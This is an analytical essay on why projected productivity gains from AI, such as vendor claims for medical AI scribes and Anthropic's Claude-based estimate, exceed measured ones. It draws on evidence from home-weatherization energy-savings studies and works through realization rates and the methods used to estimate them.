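# Why projected productivity gains from AI differ from measured ones

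## What is projected, what is measured, and how the two are compared

Productivity is how much people, firms or economies produce from the work and equipment they put in. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT brought generative AI into general use, software vendors, AI laboratories and economists have published estimates of how much the technology will raise productivity. Researchers measuring its effects in workplaces that adopted the tools often find smaller gains than the estimates, and sometimes find that a clear gain at one stage of the work has nearly vanished by the next.

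Medical note-taking offers an unusually direct comparison. AI scribes record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct. When Microsoft (2025) announced its Dragon Copilot assistant, it stated that clinicians who used its scribe, DAX Copilot, reported saving five minutes per patient encounter, based on its own survey of 879 clinicians in July 2024. The following winter, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of the same product, described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They randomly assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working, and measured how long each physician spent writing a note. Time per note fell by 1.7% in the DAX group relative to the usual-care group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The saving was five seconds a note, according to EMARKETER's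 *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians in the other two groups spent roughly four and a half minutes on a note before the trial began, so a five-minute saving would exceed the time they spent on the whole note. The trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a 9.4% reduction in time per note to a 5.9% increase. Even a 9.4% reduction would save only about 25 seconds on such a note.

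So the two figures differ by a factor of sixty, partly because they describe different quantities. Working out how much of the gap this explains requires a few definitions.

### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output divided by labor, for example sales per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, mainly labor and capital (equipment, buildings, and software the firm owns).

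A hypothetical firm sells $1,000,000 of services a year with 10,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour. The next year it sells $1,060,000 with the same hours, so its labor productivity has risen 6%, to $106 an hour. It has also bought servers and software that increased its capital by 10%. If capital accounts for 30% of the firm's costs, economists attribute 3 percentage points of the growth (30% of 10%) to the new equipment and call this part capital deepening. The other 3 points are growth in total factor productivity, meaning the firm produced more with the same amount of labor and capital.

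*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to a survey of 734 financial executives. It subtracted the employment growth that each executive credited to AI from the revenue growth they credited to it, which gave an average labor productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025. In the executives' forecasts for 2026, capital deepening accounts for only a small share of the gain, because the typical firm rents its AI by subscription. The remainder is harder to interpret than in the example above, because a rented tool isn't counted in the firm's capital and the subscription fee isn't subtracted from revenue. Part of what looks like total factor productivity may therefore be the contribution of a purchased service.

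### From a task to a national economy

A productivity gain can apply to a single task, a worker's week, a finished product, a firm's profit or a national economy. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a paper on firm-level returns to AI, groups the existing evidence in a similar way and cautions that gains on tasks do not carry over one for one to the labor market.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) tracked 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health institutions. It compared changes in time use and number of visits between the 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe and those who did not.

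| Level | Outcome | Change with a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Documentation time per 8 hours of scheduled patient care | −16.0 minutes (10%) |
| Worker's day | All time in the electronic record, on the same basis | −13.4 minutes (3%) |
| Finished product | Patient visits per week | +0.49 (1.7%) |
| Firm | Visit revenue per clinician per month | +$167 |

A vendor who quotes the 10% and a finance director who sees only the $167 are both right, though the $167 is revenue, and the institution still has to pay for the scribe out of it. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, found that savings shrank in a similar way in Singapore, where observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. Documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but total time per patient fell only from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a change that was not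 statistically significant. Europa Press reported the same pattern in the headline of its October 2026 article *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes*: doctors save time on reports, but their productivity does not rise.

National figures need the most care with units because some are cumulative and others are annual. Fortune (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate of 1.9% excess cumulative productivity growth over the roughly three years since ChatGPT appeared, alongside the economist Daron Acemoglu's projection of 0.5% over the next decade. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* projects that better use of AI could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. Over ten years, that would compound to at least 5%, compared with Acemoglu's 0.5%.

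### How a 50% saving becomes 3%

A hypothetical insurance office shows why measured gains can be smaller than projected ones even when nobody has exaggerated. Ten people each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. Each claim takes four hours of staff time, spent phoning the claimant, checking documents, negotiating with the repair shop and writing the decision letter. The letter takes 24 minutes. The office settles 100 claims a week.

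The office then buys an AI tool that halves the time it takes to write a letter. The vendor could accurately describe this as a 50% time saving or a 100% increase in writing speed, which is one reason to check whether a percentage refers to time or to speed. Letters made up a tenth of the work, so halving the time spent on them frees a twentieth of the total. A claim now takes 3 hours and 48 minutes, and if the staff put all the freed time into more claims, they settle 105 in 400 hours. If they use the tool for only 60% of letters, they settle 103.

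In general, if a task takes up a share *s* of working time, and a tool cuts its duration by a fraction *c* on a share *u* of occasions, then output per hour rises by

1 / (1 − *s* × *c* × *u*) − 1

which here is 1 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6) − 1, or 3.1%. This is the favorable case. If the supervisor who signs settlements can get through only 100 a week, the office still settles 100, and the staff have a slightly easier week.

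The percentage gain does not always shrink as the measure gets broader, though. Suppose the office earns $200 a claim and has costs of $18,000 a week, leaving a profit of $2,000. Processing about three more claims brings in about $620. After $100 for the subscription, profit has risen by 26%. The same tool has produced a gain of 50%, 3% or 26%, depending on what is measured, and someone with a reason to prefer one of these numbers can quote it without lying.

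### Projected gain, measured gain and realization rate

The *projected gain* is the productivity improvement predicted for a tool before anyone has measured its effect in use. The *measured gain* is the improvement researchers find after deployment by comparing results with a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the tool. The *shortfall* is the projected gain minus the measured gain, and the *realization rate* is the measured gain divided by the projected gain. If a vendor promised that the insurance office would process 10% more claims and the measured gain was 3%, the shortfall is 7 percentage points and the realization rate is 30%. Energy economists use the same ratio to compare promised savings from home insulation with savings measured from utility bills.

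Estimating a tool's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. In the UCLA trial, physicians using the Nabla scribe cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so only the other 23 seconds count as the tool's effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the effect look nearly twice as large.

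A realization rate is meaningful only if both figures cover the same outcome, people and period. Five seconds divided by five minutes gives a rate under 2%, but the two figures differ in all three respects. Microsoft reported the time clinicians believed they saved per encounter, while Lukac and colleagues measured writing time per note. Microsoft surveyed people who were using the product, whereas the trial average covers every physician assigned to DAX, and they used it in only 33.5% of visits. The dates also differ by several months. If the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, it was about 15 seconds in each, which still leaves most of the gap. The rest is some mixture of poor recall, a broader idea of what documentation includes and differences between the physicians, which can't be separated using these two figures alone.

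The same problem arises when the outcomes are better matched. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, providers in simulated primary care visits spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe, while Rotenstein and colleagues found a 10% reduction in the field. The simulation compared visits with and without the scribe, but the field study counted everyone who had access, however seldom they used it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the record system's logs showed 13.6 minutes a day saved on notes, yet most clinicians reported saving hours a week. Part of the gap comes from the units, since 13.6 minutes a day is more than an hour over a five-day week. The survey also covered everyone in the pilot and included after-hours work, whereas the logs covered heavy users and the time they spent writing notes.

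Dividing one survey figure by another does not always show how much of a projected gain was realized. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that over 80% of firms report no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years, and that firms forecast a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three. The periods do not overlap, so a realization rate cannot be computed until the forecast years have passed. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) contrasts the 80% of employees in its title with the 37% of organizations that see any effect on operating profit. These are shares of employees and of organizations, and neither measures the size of a gain.

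### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

In a *randomized trial*, chance decides which people or tasks get the tool. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, so the group without the tool shows what would have happened in the other group if it hadn't had the tool. But trials tend to be short and local. The UCLA trial lasted two months at one academic medical center.

An *event study* compares outcomes before and after adoption with outcomes among similar people or firms that have not yet adopted. Rotenstein and colleagues used one to check their estimates, and their raw averages show why the comparison group is needed. Weekly visits among scribe adopters fell from 28.2 to 26.8 after scribes arrived at their institutions, which on its own would suggest that scribes reduced visits. But visits among the other clinicians fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5, and after adjustment,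 adoption was associated with about half a visit more per week. The method assumes that outcomes in the two groups followed parallel trends before adoption, which they mostly did here.

A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by measuring people or tasks that differ from those the claim is about. At four of the five institutions clinicians opted in to the scribe, and those who expected it to help were presumably quicker to do so. Clinicians who used it in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight patient hours instead of 16, but they chose to use it that much, perhaps because it suited their patients, so a hospital cannot count on the same savings from reluctant clinicians. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, only 32% of users reached that level. That figure includes 452 adopters with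 no recorded usage, who were counted as below the threshold. Excluding them raises it to 43%.

### Measured gains can be too low

Minutes per note leave out other gains that a hospital may value. The DAX physicians at UCLA saved no detectable time, but their task-load scores fell about 40 points more than the control group's on a 400-point scale, and their burnout scores improved. The researchers want larger trials to confirm the task-load and burnout results. In Singapore, the share of the consultation that clinicians spent in eye contact with the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1%.

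*Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity boost, addresses the objection that standard metrics overlook quality, mental effort and wider scope of work. It argues that a badly staffed organization will lose the benefit whichever metric it uses. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the unmeasured part of the benefit is.

Timing can also lower a measurement. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported larger gains in output per worker than their own revenue and staffing figures implied. The researchers suspect that revenue lags behind, and note that the gains reported for 2025 match those implied by the figures for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the same executives' forecasts, so consistent optimism could also explain the match. Measurements also become outdated as the software changes. The UCLA trial tested software from late 2024,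 and a newer version could do better or worse.

### Where a shortfall can come from

The person making the projection may begin with optimistic inputs, such as savings from simulated visits. Workers may misjudge how long a task takes them, so researchers have run trials comparing software developers' estimates with measured times. People may also change their mix of tasks once some become faster, so that the hours used in the projection no longer describe the job. Bottlenecks, the stages of work that AI speeds up little, can limit the total gain. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* gives the example of a developer who codes twice as fast but still waits for code review, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers with AI write much more code without releasing as much more software. Poor implementation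 can waste a good tool, and a real gain can stay hidden for years while firms reorganize around the tool. Whoever makes the projection may also profit from a high number. Microsoft has since published a newer figure for its scribe, 4.15 minutes of documentation saved per patient at Cooper University Health Care in New Jersey, which comes from a Microsoft survey of 30 users, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI*.

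## What happened when promised energy savings were checked

Energy economists came across the shortfall while studying why many households never buy insulation, draft sealing or efficient appliances, even though on paper many of these pay for themselves through lower bills. By the time Jaffe and Stavins took up the question in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap* (1994), people in energy policy routinely asserted that there was a gap between actual and optimal energy use. They replied that the size of the gap depends on what "optimal" means, and they separated five meanings of it.

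*Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015) uses "energy paradox" for cases where buyers pass up a technology that would pay off for them, and "energy-efficiency gap" for cases where they pass up one that would benefit society as a whole. Other economists often use "energy-efficiency gap" for the first case too. That first case is the one that resembles a firm deciding whether to buy software.

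### Is the buyer wrong, or the forecast?

Gerarden and colleagues break down the cost that a sensible buyer tries to minimize roughly like this:

K(E) + O(E, P) × D(r, T) + other costs

K is the price of equipment that uses energy E each year. O is the yearly running cost when energy costs P, and D converts T years of running costs into today's money at discount rate r. The other costs include the trouble of getting the work done.

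Some explanations for the gap involve markets. For instance, a landlord who buys the furnace has little reason to care about the tenant's gas bill. Others involve habits of mind such as inattention and short-sightedness. Both kinds start from the engineer's estimate of the energy saved and attribute the gap to the buyer or the buyer's situation. A third possibility is that the estimate is wrong. If a retrofit saves only a third of the energy promised, a household that turned it down may have decided well, whatever its reasons.

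Telling these apart requires someone to measure the savings, and for a long time few economists did so with a convincing counterfactual.

### The Michigan experiment

The Weatherization Assistance Program has insulated and repaired the homes of more than seven million low-income American households since 1976, at no charge to them. An auditor first enters details about the house's condition into software called the National Energy Audit Tool (NEAT), which estimates how much each possible improvement would save. The program pays only for improvements with estimated savings of at least a dollar for every dollar spent.

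Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver*, tested those estimates in Michigan. They couldn't refuse a federal benefit to eligible families, so instead of randomizing who got weatherization, they randomized who was encouraged to apply for it. They randomly selected roughly a quarter of a sample of about 30,000 households that looked eligible. A canvassing firm made almost 7,000 visits and more than 32,000 phone calls to those households and helped with the paperwork. The rest could apply on their own.

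The campaign raised the share of homes weatherized from under 1% to about 6%. The researchers compared the energy use of everyone in the encouraged group, weatherized or not, with that of everyone in the control group, and in effect divided the difference by the five-point difference in participation. For example, if the encouraged group as a whole used 1% less energy, and encouragement affected energy use only by getting 5 more homes in every 100 weatherized, those 5 homes must have cut their use by about 20% on average.

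The estimated saving is 20% of a home's energy use, or 17 million British thermal units (MMBtu) a year. NEAT projected 56, so the realization rate was about 30%. The rate was higher in dollars, at 36% ($232 a year of a projected $653), because electricity savings came closer to their projections than gas savings did and electricity costs more per unit of energy. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 30%. But even a 30% saving would be only about 27 MMBtu, half the projection.

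These figures come from a January 2018 manuscript of the published article. In the working paper that set off the public argument (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015), projected savings were roughly 2.5 times actual savings. In the later version, they were more than three times actual savings, and this is the better figure to use.

The work cost $4,585 per home on average. Assuming the savings last 16 years and a 6% discount rate, the energy saved was worth about $2,349, or half the cost. For a household paying the full cost, NEAT's projections implied a return of nearly 12% a year, while the measured savings implied a loss of 2.3% a year. Fowlie and colleagues concluded that, at least for home retrofits, "there may not be much of an efficiency gap to explain."

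### Did people just turn up the heat?

Engineers could explain the shortfall by the rebound effect. When heating gets cheaper, people may keep their homes warmer, so a retrofit can work as designed and still save less energy than projected. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred this effect by assuming the engineering estimate was right and attributing the missing savings to behavior.

On cold days in March and early April 2013, Fowlie and colleagues sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures at 6,400 households, and 688 let them do so. Weatherized homes were about two-thirds of a degree Fahrenheit warmer than the others, a difference that could be due to chance, but their thermostats were set about half a degree lower. Perhaps better-sealed walls made a lower setting comfortable.

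The researchers also calculated the most a household could gain from the extra warmth. One more degree of heat for a month cost $2.17 before weatherization and $1.67 after. A household that declined the extra degree at the old price but takes it at the new one must value it between the two prices, so it gains at most 50 cents per degree per month. For two-thirds of a degree over a six-month winter, that is at most about $2 a year.

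The researchers also tested other explanations. Costs were no higher than for similar work in a Wisconsin program open to better-off households, and the winters were colder than usual, which should have increased the savings. A rough measure of contractor experience did not predict realization rates. That left the NEAT software as the most likely explanation. It had overestimated the homes' gas use before any work began by more than 25%, which would tend to make its savings estimates too high.

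The low uptake of free weatherization fits less well with the idea that households were right to stay away. A household that accepted it could expect to save a couple of hundred dollars a year, yet about 94% of the encouraged group went without. Some applicants turned out to be ineligible, and others never finished the forms, which required utility bills, proof of earnings and deeds to the home. Low returns cannot explain why people leave insulation unclaimed when it is free. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that people were put off by the burden of applying and by doubts about whether an application would succeed.

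### Splitting the shortfall in Illinois

Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, asked how much of the shortfall, which they call the performance wedge, comes from each of three causes. They had utility records for more than 9,800 homes that the same federal program weatherized in Illinois between 2009 and 2016, along with the audits, the spending on each improvement and the contractor's name.

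A machine-learning model predicted how much energy each home would have used without weatherization. It was trained only on months before the work, using weather, the structure of the house and who lived there. Data from homes still waiting to be weatherized showed how energy use was changing in general. Subtracting actual from predicted use gave the measured saving, which averaged about 15% of energy use. The program's audit software, which was not NEAT, had projected 29%, so about 51% of the projected savings materialized.

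To look for errors in the audit software, the researchers compared the shortfall across homes with different spending on five major improvements, holding the contractor, house, household and weather constant. Homes with more than $300 of wall insulation had a shortfall 13 to 20 percentage points larger than comparable homes with none. New furnaces, if anything, did slightly better than projected. The researchers calculated that the average shortfall would drop by up to 41% if it had no association with spending on the five improvements. Most of that drop came from wall insulation, although fewer than a third of the homes received any.

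Workmanship was harder to isolate, because a contractor with poor results might just have been sent to difficult houses. So the researchers predicted each contractor's quality in a given year partly from the savings on that contractor's jobs the year before, reasoning that bad work would repeat but bad luck with houses shouldn't. If all 97 contractors had performed like the top 5%, the average shortfall would have fallen by 43%, from 15.4 to 8.8 percentage points.

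The researchers had no indoor temperature readings to measure rebound, so they used a national study that had measured temperatures before and after weatherization and found homes about 0.3°F warmer. They simulated increases of 0.2 to 0.6°F, and an increase of 0.4°F would account for about 6% of the shortfall. Two studies with different methods both found that rebound was a minor cause, at least for heating in cold states.

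The estimates of 41%, 43% and 6% do not add up to an explanation for 90% of the shortfall, because Christensen and colleagues present each as an upper bound. If a crew leaves gaps in a wall that the software assumed would be full, either correcting the software's assumption or sending a better crew would remove the shortfall, so the software and contractor estimates can include the same missing savings. This overlap looks small in the Illinois data, since allowing for it in wall insulation changed the contractor result by only about two percentage points.

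The 43% reduction also assumes that every contractor matches the 95th percentile. If they matched the 75th instead, the reduction would be 16%. Better software and better work would both shrink the shortfall, but software would do so by lowering the projected savings, and only better work would lower the homeowner's bill.

### How typical is a shortfall?

Other evaluations mostly find one, though its size varies a lot.

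| Program | Share of projected savings realized | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan weatherization | 30% of energy, 36% of money | Fowlie and colleagues |
| Illinois weatherization | 51% | Christensen and colleagues |
| Wisconsin utility program | 58% | Christensen and colleagues |
| Massachusetts insulation and air sealing | 73% | Christensen and colleagues |
| New York weatherization | 57–69% | Gerarden and colleagues |
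| Mexican refrigerator replacement | about 25% | Gerarden and colleagues |
| US utility programs reviewed in 1991, homes | 15–117% | Gerarden and colleagues |
| US utility programs reviewed in 1991, commercial buildings | 36–248% | Gerarden and colleagues |

The table gives Wisconsin a rate of 58%, but Fowlie and colleagues cite a rate of 29% from the same evaluation, counting only natural gas. In Mexico, replacing old air conditioners raised electricity use, which is consistent with a large rebound. Some of the older commercial programs, by contrast, saved more than twice what engineers had promised. Gerarden and colleagues suspect that researchers may have picked the most exaggerated projections to check, which would make the typical shortfall look worse than it is.

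*A systematic review of energy efficiency home retrofit evaluation studies* (Giandomenico, Papineau and Rivers, 2020) found realization rates, the share of projected savings actually achieved, from 25% to 85% among the programs that reported one, with an average of about 58%. Measured savings also depended on how evaluators estimated what energy use would have been without the retrofit. Savings were about 13% of energy use in simple before-and-after comparisons and 6.8% in randomized trials.

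The review included only three randomized trials, and they covered different programs from the other studies, which may explain some of that difference. The difference was reversed in Michigan, where estimated savings were 20% in the experiment and 8% to 10% in a comparison of weatherized homes with other applicants. Fowlie and colleagues think errors in the program's records may have lowered the second figure. The published version of the review, Giandomenico, Papineau and Rivers (2022), covers 39 evaluations and reports an average saving of about 7.2%.

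### The defenders' replies

The Michigan working paper angered people who run and promote efficiency programs, but few of them disputed its savings estimate. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said in *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* that it had found no problem with the estimate. In *Why Economists and Energy Efficiency Practitioners Need to Work Together*, Nadel (2016) accepted that the Michigan audits had overestimated savings and recommended calibrating audits to actual bills. Nadel headed the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research group that favors efficiency programs. He objected that only 436 homes in the experiment supplied usable data, but the larger comparison, which doesn't depend on the experiment, found even smaller savings.

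NRDC objected to the comparison with NEAT because agencies use the software to rank improvements within a house, not to measure savings. The objection has some force, since an audit tool that overstated everything by the same proportion would still rank improvements correctly. However, the program also uses the projected dollar figure as a cutoff, so even a uniform overstatement lets through work that won't pay for itself. The Illinois errors also weren't uniform, and software that overrates wall insulation relative to furnaces will steer money toward walls.

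The defenders had a stronger argument about the program's purpose. ACEEE (2015) pointed out that weatherization is also meant to make homes safer and healthier, and cited early results from a national evaluation of 30,000 homes that put benefits at about 1.7 times costs. Fowlie and colleagues found that the evaluation credited a typical retrofit with almost $5,000 in avoided deaths, extrapolated from households' answers about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. They also objected that it left out the harm to health from the increases in radon and formaldehyde recorded in weatherized homes. Their doubts about the $5,000 are persuasive, but they don't show that the health benefit is zero.

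NRDC and Nadel both objected to counting home repairs as a cost of saving energy. Repairs and safety work made up about a fifth of spending on the average Michigan home. Subtracting them from the $4,585 leaves roughly $3,700, still more than the energy savings were worth under any of the lifetimes and discount rates that Fowlie and colleagues tried. NRDC and Nadel also objected to judging residential efficiency programs in general by this one, and Fowlie herself told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the study was "not a litmus test for all residential efficiency programs." Low-income weatherization is among the most expensive ways to save energy. According to figures Nadel quotes, it costs 14.2 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, compared with 2.1 cents for rebates on consumer products.

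An investment that falls short of its projected savings can still be worthwhile if the projection exceeded the cost by enough. It breaks even when its realization rate equals its cost divided by its projected benefit. In Michigan, NEAT projected $9,810 in lifetime savings on work costing $4,585, so a realization rate of 47% would have been enough to break even, but the actual rate was about 30%.

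The Illinois program, where homes achieved 51% of projected savings, came close to breaking even. At retail energy prices, the average home saved $232 more than the work cost. At prices that reflect what energy costs society, including its emissions, the average home lost $325. Returns varied widely. A dollar spent on the best-performing quarter of homes returned about $1.55, while a dollar spent on the worst quarter returned about $0.45. Even in the best homes, where the work was a good investment, savings fell well short of the audit's projections.

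### Can slow adoption of AI be read the same way?

The same two explanations are possible when a firm holds back from AI. People who trust the projections will blame inertia, ignorance or timid management, while skeptics will think the firm has judged the returns about right. The small gains that executives report in surveys give the skeptics some support. But the surveys include firms that barely use the tools, and they are weak evidence of what a hesitant firm would gain from using them seriously.

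The Michigan study addressed this problem by encouraging randomly chosen households to join, so it could measure savings among those that joined only because of the encouragement. This was the group whose reluctance needed explaining. A similar study of AI would offer adoption help to randomly chosen firms and compare their output with that of other firms. Without a study like this, a low adoption rate doesn't show whether firms are right to hold back.

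Just as few people claimed the free insulation, physicians in the UCLA trial who were given a free AI scribe used it in only about a third of visits. They may have been passing up time savings, or they may have found that it didn't help in the other visits.

Firms also have more reason to wait than homeowners do, because software will probably improve within a year, while insulation will stay much the same. A firm that waits can learn from other firms' mistakes too. Delay can therefore make sense even if the projected gain is real, provided the firm doesn't fall too far behind. In this respect, slow adoption of AI is even weaker evidence of irrationality than slow adoption of insulation.

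### Where the comparison with AI holds

An energy audit program adds up the savings from each improvement to a house, and an AI projection multiplies the minutes saved on a task by the number of tasks. In both cases, any error in the starting figure carries into the total. The Illinois software could overestimate consumption in the most frugal homes by a factor of 5.5, and so project savings on energy that nobody was using. Microsoft's figure of five minutes saved per patient may involve a similar mistake about the baseline, since physicians in the UCLA trial typically spent less than that on a whole note.

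Energy savings also depend on installation. Illinois contractors doing the same kinds of job under the same inspection regime achieved consistently different savings. Installation probably matters for AI too, since firms differ in how they train staff and connect the tool to their records. However, the 43% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Insulation stays in place after a crew installs it and an inspector checks the work, but much of the work of installing an AI tool falls to individual users, who decide every day when to use it and how carefully to check its output.

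AI users change their mix of tasks when some become faster, much as a household might turn up its thermostat when heating becomes cheaper, but the size of the change probably differs. Rebound was small in Michigan and Illinois partly because people want only so much warmth. The unweatherized homes in the Michigan survey were already at around 70 degrees, and few people want 80. Demand for emails, slide decks or software has no such obvious limit. The small rebound in heating is therefore weak evidence that AI users' behavior will change little.

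In both energy efficiency and AI, there are also people making projections who have something to gain from them. Fowlie and colleagues describe hundreds of evaluations commissioned by parties with a stake in the result, such as utilities that could face penalties if their programs underperformed, and note that industry contracts don't penalize firms when savings fail to appear. Software vendors have an even more direct interest. Yet the NEAT projections came from a government tool whose developers weren't selling insulation, and they were still more than three times too high. Honest projections can be that far off, so a large gap between an AI vendor's projection and the measured gains isn't in itself evidence of bad faith.

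### Where it breaks down

The first difference is that energy use is easier to measure than office productivity. Fowlie and colleagues had six years of monthly gas and electricity readings, in units that mean the same thing in every house. Office work has no equivalent measure. The number of insurance claims settled per week comes close, but the value of a legal memo or a marketing plan has no standard unit. When a measured AI gain falls short of the projected one, either the projection or the measurement may be wrong. With energy savings, measurement error is a much less plausible explanation.

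Even for houses, metered energy use can be hard to interpret. Nadel describes a Florida study in which simulations predicted that homes built to the 2009 energy code would use about half as much energy for heating, cooling and hot water as homes built to the code of the mid-1980s. The measured difference was 7% to 13%. The code was working, but owners of the older homes had replaced their furnaces and air conditioners over the years, so the comparison group had improved. Evaluators of AI tools will see their comparison groups change faster, because workers in a control group may already be using a chatbot of their own.

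Unlike insulation, AI software also keeps changing while it is being evaluated. Fowlie and colleagues could measure savings for two or three years after the work and reasonably assume the same savings for the rest of its 16-year life, but a realization rate for AI needs a date. The rate won't necessarily rise as the software improves, because vendors can raise their projections too.

The last difference is what counts as a gain. A retrofit provides much the same warmth for less fuel, so the savings can't exceed the heating bill. AI can also let people do work they would not otherwise have attempted. For example, a small firm might analyze data it could never have paid an analyst to look at. A measure of time saved on existing tasks will miss that work, or count it as a loss if it takes extra hours. If the projection also leaves it out, the realization rate compares two incomplete numbers,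 and the true gain could be higher than both.

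## How projections of AI productivity are calculated

Economists project the effect of AI on a whole country from three inputs: the share of the nation's work that AI can speed up, the average saving on that work, and how widely people will use AI. They multiply the three and add up the results across occupations. Suppose AI can help with 20% of all work, cuts the cost of that work by 25%, and reaches 40% of the people who do it. The saving is then 2% of all costs (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40).

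Each of those inputs is an estimate, and forecasters who broadly agree on the method have projected gains of about 1% to 20% over ten years.

### Hulten's theorem

The sum rests on a result named after the economist Charles Hulten. In a column for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu gives the short version: the gain in total factor productivity is the share of tasks that AI automates times the average cost saving. With many tasks, each with its own saving, the formula is

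Δ ln TFP = Σ Dᵢ × Δ ln Aᵢ

Aᵢ is how much of task *i* people get done in an hour, and Δ ln is the change in the natural logarithm, which is almost the same as the percentage change when changes are small. Dᵢ is the task's weight in the economy, which is the value of what it produces divided by GDP. For tasks that people do, the weight is roughly the task's share of all wages times the share of national income that goes to labor.

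For example, if letter-writing accounts for 1% of a country's wages and labor receives 60% of national income, the task's weight is 0.6%. A tool that halves the time each letter takes doubles Aᵢ. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, total factor productivity rises by about 0.4% (0.6% × 0.69). If firms then add equipment in proportion to their higher output, labor productivity rises by about 0.7% (0.4% ÷ 0.6). Some forecasters quote the first figure and others the second, which makes their projections look further apart than they are.

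The weights are based on spending because, in a competitive market, employers pay roughly what a task is worth to them. Monopolies and other distortions weaken that link. The theorem is also a first-order approximation, so it is less accurate for large changes, such as a tool that makes people five times as fast.

### Anthropic's estimate

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models, published a projection that starts from real use of its Claude.ai chat service. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimate how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do each task without AI, and how many minutes the user spent doing it with Claude. The average estimate without AI was 1.4 hours, and the two estimates together implied a time saving of about 80%.

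They then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. Claude estimated how much of the working week each task takes (for programmers, 23% goes on writing and maintaining code), and each occupation's share of national pay came from government wage data. They counted tasks missing from the sample as having no gain.

An 80% saving makes a worker five times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61. The published result, 1.8% a year for ten years, is a total of about 0.18. Dividing that by 1.61 gives 0.11, so the tasks in the sample must carry roughly 11% of US wages. The whole projection then reduces to one line:

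0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18, or about 1.8% a year over ten years

The projection is an approximation because the saving varied by task, from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports. Compounded, the projected gain is about 19%. US labor productivity has grown 1.8% a year since 2019, so the projection would double that rate. The corresponding figure for total factor productivity is 1.1% a year. Software developers account for 19% of the projected gain.

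### How good are Claude's time estimates?

Tamkin and McCrory tested how well Claude estimates the time tasks take, using 1,000 software tickets, which are short descriptions of a bug or a wanted feature. The tickets came from open-source projects that had tracked how long the work took. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is random. Claude scored 0.44 and the developers' own estimates scored 0.50. This is a respectable result for Claude, which saw only the title and text of each ticket, while the developers knew the code. The developers did much better on a second measure, which compares the logarithms of the times instead of their order, scoring 0.67 to Claude's 0.46.

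A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high. If Claude had doubled every estimate, the correlation would still have been 0.44. But the projection depends heavily on how high the estimates are. If the estimated unaided times are twice the real ones, the true speedup is 2.5, and 0.11 × ln 2.5 gives 1.0% a year instead of 1.8%. Claude tended to guess too high overall, although it guessed too low on long tasks.

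The tickets also tested only one of the two time estimates, because Tamkin and McCrory had no records of how long people spent working with Claude. Claude's estimates of that time are probably too low. They prompted Claude to include any relevant work outside the chat, but it has no access to that work. Someone who uses Claude to draft a contract still has to check it, correct it and fit it to the client's case, perhaps over several more sessions. Tamkin and McCrory call this missing information the most notable limit of their method.

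An 80% saving on a task that takes 1.4 hours leaves about 17 minutes of work with Claude. If checking and finishing took another half hour, the task would take 47 minutes instead of 84, and the projected productivity gain would fall to about 0.6% a year. The formula gives about the same gain for a time saving of 40%, one of the results that Tamkin and McCrory quote from randomized trials. The other results they quote are savings of 56%, 26% and 14%, and a loss of time.

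People also presumably bring Claude the work it suits, whereas the projection applies the saving to every instance of the task in the economy. It also assumes that everyone will use AI within ten years. If people used it in only about a third of cases, as the UCLA physicians did with their scribes, the projected gain would fall from 1.8% a year to 0.6%.

Some omissions lower the result. The estimate leaves out the time an employer spends finding and briefing a professional. The calculation also excludes gains from reorganizing businesses around AI and from faster scientific research. But the saving per task, the input that makes this projection so large, looks more likely to be too high than too low.

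### The January 2026 revision

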